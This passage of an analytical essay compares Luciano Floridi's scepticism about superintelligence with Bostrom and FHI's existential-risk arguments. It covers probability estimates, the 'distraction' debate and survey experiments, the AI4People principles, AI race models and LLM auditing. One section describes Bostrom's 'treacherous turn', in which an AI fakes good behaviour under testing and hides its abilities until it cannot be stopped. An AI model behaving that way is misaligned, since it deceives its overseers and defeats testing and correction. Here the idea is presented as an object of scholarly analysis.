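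Floridi also warns against trusting experts. He likes the story of Robert Metcalfe, a pioneer of computer networking, who predicted that the internet would collapse in 1996 and promised to eat his words if it didn't. In 1997 he liquefied the article in a food processor and drank it. Researchers on the other side partly agree with Floridi. Sotala and the FHI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined past forecasts in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014) and found that experts were generally poor at predicting when AI would arrive. But experts who can't predict when AI will arrive also can't rule out that it will arrive soon, so their unreliability justifies wide uncertainty rather than the confidence Floridi draws from it.

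Whether the risk is worth spending money on depends heavily on its probability. Suppose that a research programme would cut the risk of extinction by a hundredth of its size, and count only the 8 billion or so people now alive. If the risk is 5%, the programme saves 8 billion × 0.05 × 0.01 = 4 million lives on average. If the risk is one in a billion, it saves 0.08 of a life, and almost any other use of the money would be better. Danaher similarly notes that a risk of 0.05 or 0.1 may be enough to act on but an infinitesimal one is not. Floridi calls superintelligence "ludicrously implausible" in the 2015 piece but gives no figure. If he means one in fifty, it doesn't follow that we should ignore the risk. If he means one in a billion, he is right to ignore it, but he needs much better evidence for that figure than an argument from ignorance about how to build a mind.

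Bostrom has another argument that makes the probability matter much less. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he estimates that at least 10¹⁶ people could live in future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives on average. Many people will distrust this sum, and Bostrom himself listed reasons for doubt when a student asked him on Reddit to be self-critical. Adding up value across lives may be the wrong way to do ethics. If infinite amounts of value are possible, the method may imply that nothing anyone does matters. Research on extinction could also spread dangerous knowledge. None of this affects someone who thinks the risk is several per cent, since the lives of people now alive are enough to justify the work.

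Another questioner on Reddit suggested that a human describing a superintelligence is like a bear imagining a superbear with bigger claws. Bostrom replied that our ideas about superintelligence were quite possibly "very naive", but that people have to do their best and avoid overconfidence. That is a fair defence of making estimates, but also a reason to distrust the details of any particular scenario, including the paperclip scenario.

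### When good behaviour proves nothing

Critics of Bostrom often suggest testing a machine in a sealed environment and releasing it only when it has behaved well for long enough. Bostrom replies that a capable machine with bad goals would realise that its makers were testing it and behave well until they could no longer stop it. He calls this the treacherous turn. The machine might hide some of its abilities, or even let its makers destroy it if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals.

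Danaher compares the treacherous turn to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that certain suffering, such as that of a fawn dying alone in a forest fire, appears to serve no purpose and so probably serves none, and that a good God would not allow such suffering. Sceptical theists reply that humans cannot judge this, because God may have reasons beyond our understanding. Both they and Bostrom appeal to a mind far greater than ours to block inferences from how things seem to how they are. Many philosophers think that sceptical theism, taken seriously, undermines far too many of our other beliefs. Danaher argues that the treacherous turn may have similar effects, which either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give people a further reason to share his fears.

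Danaher offers this criticism sympathetically, to improve the argument. It is a more careful version of Floridi's complaint that Singularitarianism is irrefutable, and it identifies a real problem, which is that no amount of testing could reassure anyone if good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety.

But the treacherous turn makes tests worthless only for a machine that can deceive its testers reliably. Suppose testers begin by thinking a machine equally likely to be safe or deceptive, and that a safe one always passes. If a deceptive one always passes too, they will have learned nothing after 50 tests. If it has a 10% chance of giving itself away in each test, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 50 (0.9⁵⁰), and a machine that does pass them all is about 99.5% likely to be safe. So behaviour can be good evidence about a clumsy system, but testers of a very capable one would need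 other evidence, such as the machine's internal workings.

### The assumptions in the wider literature

In a recent review, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are harsher about the field as a whole. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 for work on AI and existential risk, and had 81 peer-reviewed papers left after removing duplicates and irrelevant results. They found bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of catastrophic tipping points. Few papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Many described an uncontrollable AI as one that had become conscious or sentient, and one stipulated that AI will develop motives as it becomes aware of its own mortality.

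Such papers deserve both this criticism and Floridi's. They tie the danger to consciousness, as Searle did, although Bostrom's argument doesn't need it. The finding is weaker evidence about the strongest version of the case, because Bareis and colleagues deliberately left out books such as *Superintelligence*, and they acknowledge that writing outside peer review dominates the debate. They also hold that nobody can prove or disprove these futures, only judge how plausible they are. That may be true of a whole extinction scenario, but some of its steps are easier to check, such as whether AI speeds up the development of better AI, or whether a system without understanding can cope outside the surroundings people have prepared for it.

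## Present harms, AI governance and the overlap between the groups

Floridi thinks fear of superintelligence is both mistaken and harmful. In his essays he calls it a rich-world worry that makes people forget poverty, unsafe water and climate change. In the 2024 interview he said 800 million people have no clean water, and added, "Now that is an existential risk." Lack of clean water isn't an existential risk in FHI's sense, but his point about priorities doesn't depend on the term.

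Spelled out, the distraction argument has four steps:

1. People have limited attention and money for the world's problems.
2. Talk of superintelligence uses up some that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. Superintelligence is so implausible that it deserves none.
4. So the talk leaves people who are suffering now worse off.

Step 2 is a testable claim about how people behave. Step 3 repeats Floridi's case against superintelligence, and the argument fails without it. Flood defences also use money that could have gone to hospitals, but people call them a distraction only if they think there will be no flood. Häggström (2024) makes much the same point in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*. He argues that there is a strong case for moving resources elsewhere if the risk is imaginary, but that efforts to silence people who work on it are misguided if it is real.

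Many others have used the argument since ChatGPT appeared. A 2023 editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* (2024) discusses, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for humanity's survival must not distract policymakers, though it added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024), which quotes the committee, adds a mechanism missing from Floridi's version of the rich-world objection. It argues that wealthy countries' fears drive yet more investment into the digital economy, while poorer countries bear the burden.

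### Who gains from the fear

In the 2024 interview Floridi also criticised the motives of the people now promoting the idea of the Singularity. Earlier Singularitarians at least believed in it, he said, but these people make money from it or run big research laboratories. His example was Elon Musk, who signed a 2023 open letter on the dangers of AI and within days was buying the technology for his own AI company.

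People's testimony for a belief is less trustworthy when they stand to profit from it, but Bostrom's argument doesn't rest on testimony and is equally good or bad whether Musk or a philosopher makes it. Musk's behaviour doesn't prove that he is insincere either, since someone who thinks a dangerous race is under way may prefer to join it than to watch. Floridi could face the same charge. Facebook and Google have funded his work, and a hostile reader could say that both companies benefit when a professor says their machines will never threaten humanity. That would be unfair to Floridi for the same reason that his charge is unfair to Bostrom.

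Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make a more careful version of the charge, which doesn't require anyone to be lying, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They argue that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't. The company can therefore fund safety research and look responsible while it avoids answering for harms it is causing now. This is plausible for research, but less so for rules that would delay or block a new model, because they would cost the company money immediately.

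### An experiment with headlines

The best test of step 2 so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody could take part twice.

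Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short lead texts, all on one theme: AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms, or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

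People who saw the headlines about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the same people should have become less worried about present harms. The table shows how their ratings of those harms differed from the ratings of people who saw no headlines.

| Rating of present harms | Earlier study | June study |
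|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

The only figure that suggests distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May. It narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests (adjusted P = 0.051), and it did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible but a large one is unlikely. Only the rise of 0.18 in February stayed significant after correction.

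Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they saw. They rated the impact of the two about equally, but anyone who took extinction literally would rate it worse than misinformation, so the scale probably measures seriousness only crudely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that harms close to home, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern about AI. They conclude that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public, which is a different criticism from saying that such campaigns distract the public.

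### Money and lawmakers' time

On the forum LessWrong, where many people worry about existential risk, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* (2025) cited the Zurich result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes too far, because the experiment measured what people felt just after reading five headlines, and years of coverage might have other effects. More importantly, money and time are limited in a way that concern is not. A participant can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a foundation can spend a grant only once and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. In their first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants to rank the dangers, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

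Loi and colleagues cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, which was also FHI's largest funder, has given to AI safety research. They also cite its fellowship programme, which in 2022 placed a technology adviser, Max Katz, with the US senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that people worried about existential risk have access to lawmakers. To show that this concern distracts from present harms, one would also need to know what Heinrich would have worked on otherwise, and whether Open Philanthropy would have spent the money on algorithmic discrimination or on malaria.

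Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who says his sympathies are with the safety side, explains why warnings about extinction could either reduce or increase attention to present harms. In his example, journalists write 100 articles a month on the dangers of AI, 30 about extinction and 70 about present harms. If the total is fixed and articles about extinction rise to 50, those about present harms fall to 50. But if the alarm makes editors more interested in AI generally and the total grows to 130, with 50 still about extinction, articles about present harms rise to 80. He cites a preliminary study by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after two open letters had put extinction in the news. However, the letters came soon after the release of GPT-4, which might have had the same effect without them.

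Häggström found that calls in the literature for the other camp to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics side, although he had expected them from both. The usual reply to such calls is that people can do both kinds of work. Gilardi agrees, and told the University of Zurich's news service that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Loi and colleagues partly agree. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on accountability now and safety later could in theory inform each other. But they object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by an almost infinite number of future people, because the result outweighs every present harm, and anyone who tries to work on both will always put extinction first. This is a good objection to Bostrom's calculation, which uses 10¹⁶ future lives, but not to estimates that count only people now alive, which leave room for other causes.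 Loi and colleagues also suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against an existential threat. If so, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on present harms.

### From 47 principles to five

During this debate, Floridi and his Oxford colleagues worked mostly on rules for existing AI. Their best-known work was a report from AI4People, a European forum launched in February 2018. Floridi chaired its scientific committee of 12 experts, and Josh Cowls, a doctoral student at Oxford, was its rapporteur. AI4People was not formally a DELab project, and its members came from universities, industry and elsewhere, so the report is better evidence of Floridi's approach than of a shared view at the lab.

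By then so many organisations had published ethical principles for AI that companies could shop around for the ones they liked. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, therefore compared six existing sets instead of writing another from scratch:

- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in January 2017
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
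- the general principles in *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics in science and new technologies
- five principles from a House of Lords committee
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and campaign groups

Floridi and Cowls (2019) limited *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* to documents that were less than three years old, concerned AI's effect on society as a whole, and came from reputable organisations of at least national scope. They left out five Asilomar principles about the conduct of research and five of the Partnership's eight tenets, which gave them 47 principles.

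They then sorted these under the four principles that doctors and philosophers commonly use in medical ethics, and added a fifth for what the four didn't cover:

- **Beneficence:** AI should promote well-being, preserve dignity and sustain the planet.
- **Non-maleficence:** it should do no harm, whether through loss of privacy, misuse or accident.
- **Autonomy:** people should decide which decisions to hand over to machines, and be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.
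- **Justice:** its benefits should be shared and it should not discriminate unfairly.
- **Explicability:** people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

Explicability is the most useful of the five principles because the others depend on it. A rejected loan applicant can't show that a system treated her unjustly if nobody can tell her how it reached its decision or who is responsible for it.

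Floridi and Cowls call the agreement among the documents "impressive and reassuring". Some of this agreement arises because the headings are broad. The Montreal Declaration promotes the well-being of all sentient creatures, while the House of Lords committee promotes the benefit of humanity. Both count as beneficence, although the two aims would lead to different judgements about a farm run by AI. Even with such broad headings, the IEEE document covers only three of the five. Floridi and Cowls warn that the documents use similar words in different senses, and that all six come from Western democracies or global initiatives.

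A European Commission expert group largely adopted the framework in its 2019 guidelines, which influenced principles that 42 countries accepted through the OECD. Floridi was a member of the expert group, so the group's adoption of the framework is not independent confirmation that he had found the right five principles.

AI4People also made 20 practical recommendations. They include monitoring systems after release, an ombudsperson for people treated unfairly by AI, and a European agency to supervise AI products, similar to the one for medicines. *How to Design AI for Social Good* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the lab, used 27 projects to derive seven factors that make a beneficial system more likely to succeed. Both works derive rules for people who build and use AI from existing documents or projects.

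AI4People also counted "underuse" as a danger. Fear and misplaced concern could lead people to reject useful AI, as happened in the public backlash against genetically modified crops. For Floridi, then, alarm about superintelligence could keep people from AI's benefits as well as distract them from its harms.

### Reasoning back from the worst outcome

FHI worked in the opposite direction, from humanity's long-term future back to the present. Sandberg says its researchers would imagine an outcome that could ruin or transform that future, ask what might lead to it, and look for something to change now. By his account, they left worthy topics to others when FHI's own work would add little.

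Their work on races between AI developers is a good example. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how a developer could rush to release a dangerous system when the winner takes everything.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, two laboratories compete for a prize worth 100. A disaster would destroy the prize and leave each of them 100 worse off. A careful winner causes a disaster 1% of the time and a hasty one 10% of the time. Laboratories that take equal care are equally likely to win, but a hasty one beats a careful one nine times out of ten. If both are careful, each can expect about 49. If one starts to hurry, it can expect about 72 and its careful rival about 1. The rival then does better to hurry too, which leaves each expecting 35, with ten times the original risk of disaster. This can happen even if neither laboratory is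 reckless or stupid, and one laboratory can't prevent it alone.

Another FHI proposal, the windfall clause, was meant to spread the gains across humanity if one company earned a vast fortune from advanced AI. While some others at FHI started from a machine with its own goals, Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get much of the benefit of superintelligence from a collection of AI services, with little need for a single agent that has goals. His picture is closer to Floridi's dishwasher than to the paperclip machine, though Drexler took superintelligence seriously.

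Comparing published principles can reveal only dangers that somebody has already written down, and it gives more weight to those that many organisations mention. Reasoning back from an imagined catastrophe can reveal neglected dangers, but an error in the first step can waste all the work that follows.

### Borrowed principles and parallel work

The two lines of work shared a source, the Asilomar principles. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Asilomar conference, is devoted largely to existential risk, and FHI took part. Asilomar supplied 18 of the 47 principles that Floridi and Cowls compared, more than any other document. They dropped its group of principles on research but kept the group on "longer-term issues", which accounted for five of the 18.

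Floridi's framework includes the danger that Good described in 1965. Under non-maleficence, whose full heading is "Privacy, Security and 'Capability Caution'", Floridi and colleagues list the threat of AI that repeatedly improves itself. They also cite a need for caution around "upper limits on future AI capabilities". The original capability caution principle advises against strong assumptions about those limits, because there is no consensus. Floridi's claim that true AI is utterly implausible looks very much like such an assumption. He could reply that he and a dozen co-authors were summarising other people's principles, which doesn't amount to endorsing them. The 2019 article kept the heading and the warning about self-improvement, but not the phrase about upper limits.

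Both groups also worked on arms races, but different ones. The Asilomar principle on arms races concerns lethal autonomous weapons (Conn, *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, 2017). In *Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race* (*Nature*, 2018), Taddeo and Floridi were concerned with states that use AI to repel cyber-attacks. An automatic defence can strike back within hours, before anyone knows who was behind the attack. The opponent responds more fiercely, and the exchange could end in a physical attack. Taddeo and Floridi wanted states to agree which targets are off limits, test their systems against those of allies before using them, and accept an outside authority, such as the UN Security Council, that could punish violations.

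In FHI's model, developers cause the damage by neglecting safety before a system is ready, while in Taddeo and Floridi's account, states cause it by retaliating with systems already in use. In both, each side acts sensibly given what it expects of the other, yet everyone ends up less safe. Both analyses also imply that restraint by one side will not be enough. Taddeo and Floridi reached this conclusion without assuming anything about superintelligence.

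FHI came closest to DELab's usual subjects in its work on deliberate misuse. It organised a workshop in 2017 that led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written by a large group from FHI and elsewhere. Sandberg notes that the institute had mainly studied risks from AI systems without human malice. Also in 2018, AI4People warned that malicious use could speed up everything from email scams to full-scale cyber-warfare.

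### Three layers of audit

The clearest joint work came later. Allan Dafoe's governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, an independent offshoot of FHI. Jonas Schuett, a researcher there, then wrote a paper with Floridi and two others from the Oxford Internet Institute. According to the institute's dates, Floridi was no longer director of DELab at that point.

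Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, start from a practical difficulty. An auditor can check a program that sorts job applications against the rules for hiring. But one company may train a language model that thousands of others adapt for purposes it never considered, and when something goes wrong it is unclear who should answer for it. They propose three audits:

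- A **governance audit** examines the company that builds and distributes the model.
- A **model audit** examines the model itself, after its initial training but before release.
- An **application audit** examines a product that uses the model.

The results of each audit inform the others. For example, if a model audit finds that a model makes worse judgements about people with foreign names, the auditor of a hiring tool built on it knows what to look for, and the auditor of the company can ask why nobody corrected the fault. Mökander and colleagues deliberately leave open who should carry out the audits and how to make companies act on them, which are probably the hardest questions.

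Their list of risks, taken from earlier research, covers discrimination, leaks of private information, misinformation, malicious use, excessive trust in chatbots, and damage to jobs and the environment. It does not include extinction, but they say in a footnote that standards for trustworthy AI should address long-term concerns about "the safety and control of AI systems" as well as immediate ones.

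AI4People recommended auditing in 2018 as a way to find unfair bias, and people who fear a loss of control also want outsiders to check developers. Lawmakers have since taken up independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois will require them every year from 2028 for large developers of the most advanced models.

The two sides can support such a law for different reasons, but those reasons affect how they would want auditors to spend their time. Someone worried about discrimination will care most about applications, where it affects job seekers and patients, while someone who fears Bostrom's treacherous turn will care more about the company and the model, and will distrust a model audit that only tests behaviour. They are likely to disagree about delaying more capable models. On Floridi's view, the delay would sacrifice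 real benefits to avoid an imaginary danger, but a person who puts the danger at 5% might think the delay worthwhile.

There is little sign that FHI and DELab planned any of this overlap together. Sandberg's final report thanks or describes many partners, including the Uehiro Centre, a reinsurance company and a sister institute in Cambridge, but never mentions Floridi, Taddeo or DELab. There may still have been seminars or conversations that he left out. Floridi and Cowls knew some of FHI's work, since they cite a 2018 report by its researcher Jeffrey Ding on China's plans for AI.
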